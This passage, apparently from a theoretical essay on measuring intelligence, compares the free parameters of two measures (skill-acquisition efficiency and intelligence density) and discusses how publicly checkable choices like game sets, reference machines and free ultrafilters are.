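| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Scope, task values, required skill, reference machine | Measures priors, experience and difficulty |
| Intelligence density | Domain, level of description, description language | Measures the system, and whether its outputs are independent |

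These choices differ in how easily other people can examine them. A tester can publish a set of games and the knowledge they assume, and a critic can then object that the games are too narrow or that some players have seen similar ones. A tester can also publish a reference machine, though its effect on a ranking is harder to trace. Nobody can publish a free ultrafilter, so two judges who used one could not check whether they had chosen the same one.
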